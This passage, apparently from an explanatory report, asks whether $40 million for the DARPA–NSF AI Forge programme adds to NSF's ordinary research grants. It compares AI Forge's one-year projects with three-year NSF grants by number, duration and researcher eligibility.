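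Whether AI Forge adds to NSF's ordinary grants depends on where the $40 million comes from. The Pentagon and NSF listed the programme among the first subjects of a new agreement in October 2026. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a press release reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, says the Pentagon will put $200 million into programmable laboratories, but not how the two agencies will divide the cost of AI Forge or over how many years.

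The money is probably additional for universities if DARPA pays, because DARPA would otherwise have spent it on other defence technology, often through companies. If NSF pays, there could be less money for grants whose topics researchers choose themselves. The NSF official who spoke for the programme at its launch (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026) heads the directorate for technology and partnerships. A different directorate awards most computer science grants, so AI Forge is less likely to replace those grants directly, but both directorates depend on the same total from Congress.

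Even with equal funding, the two kinds of support would differ. At the first cycle's cap, $40 million would pay for 26 one-year AI Forge projects, or for 66 NSF grants of $600,000. If each NSF grant lasted three years, they would support 198 years of project work instead of 26. Each NSF project would have a much smaller yearly budget and no free computing on the scale that DARPA promises, so some experiments would be impossible. But a professor on a work visa could lead one, several groups at the same university could each win one, and a group whose first method failed would have two more years to try another.
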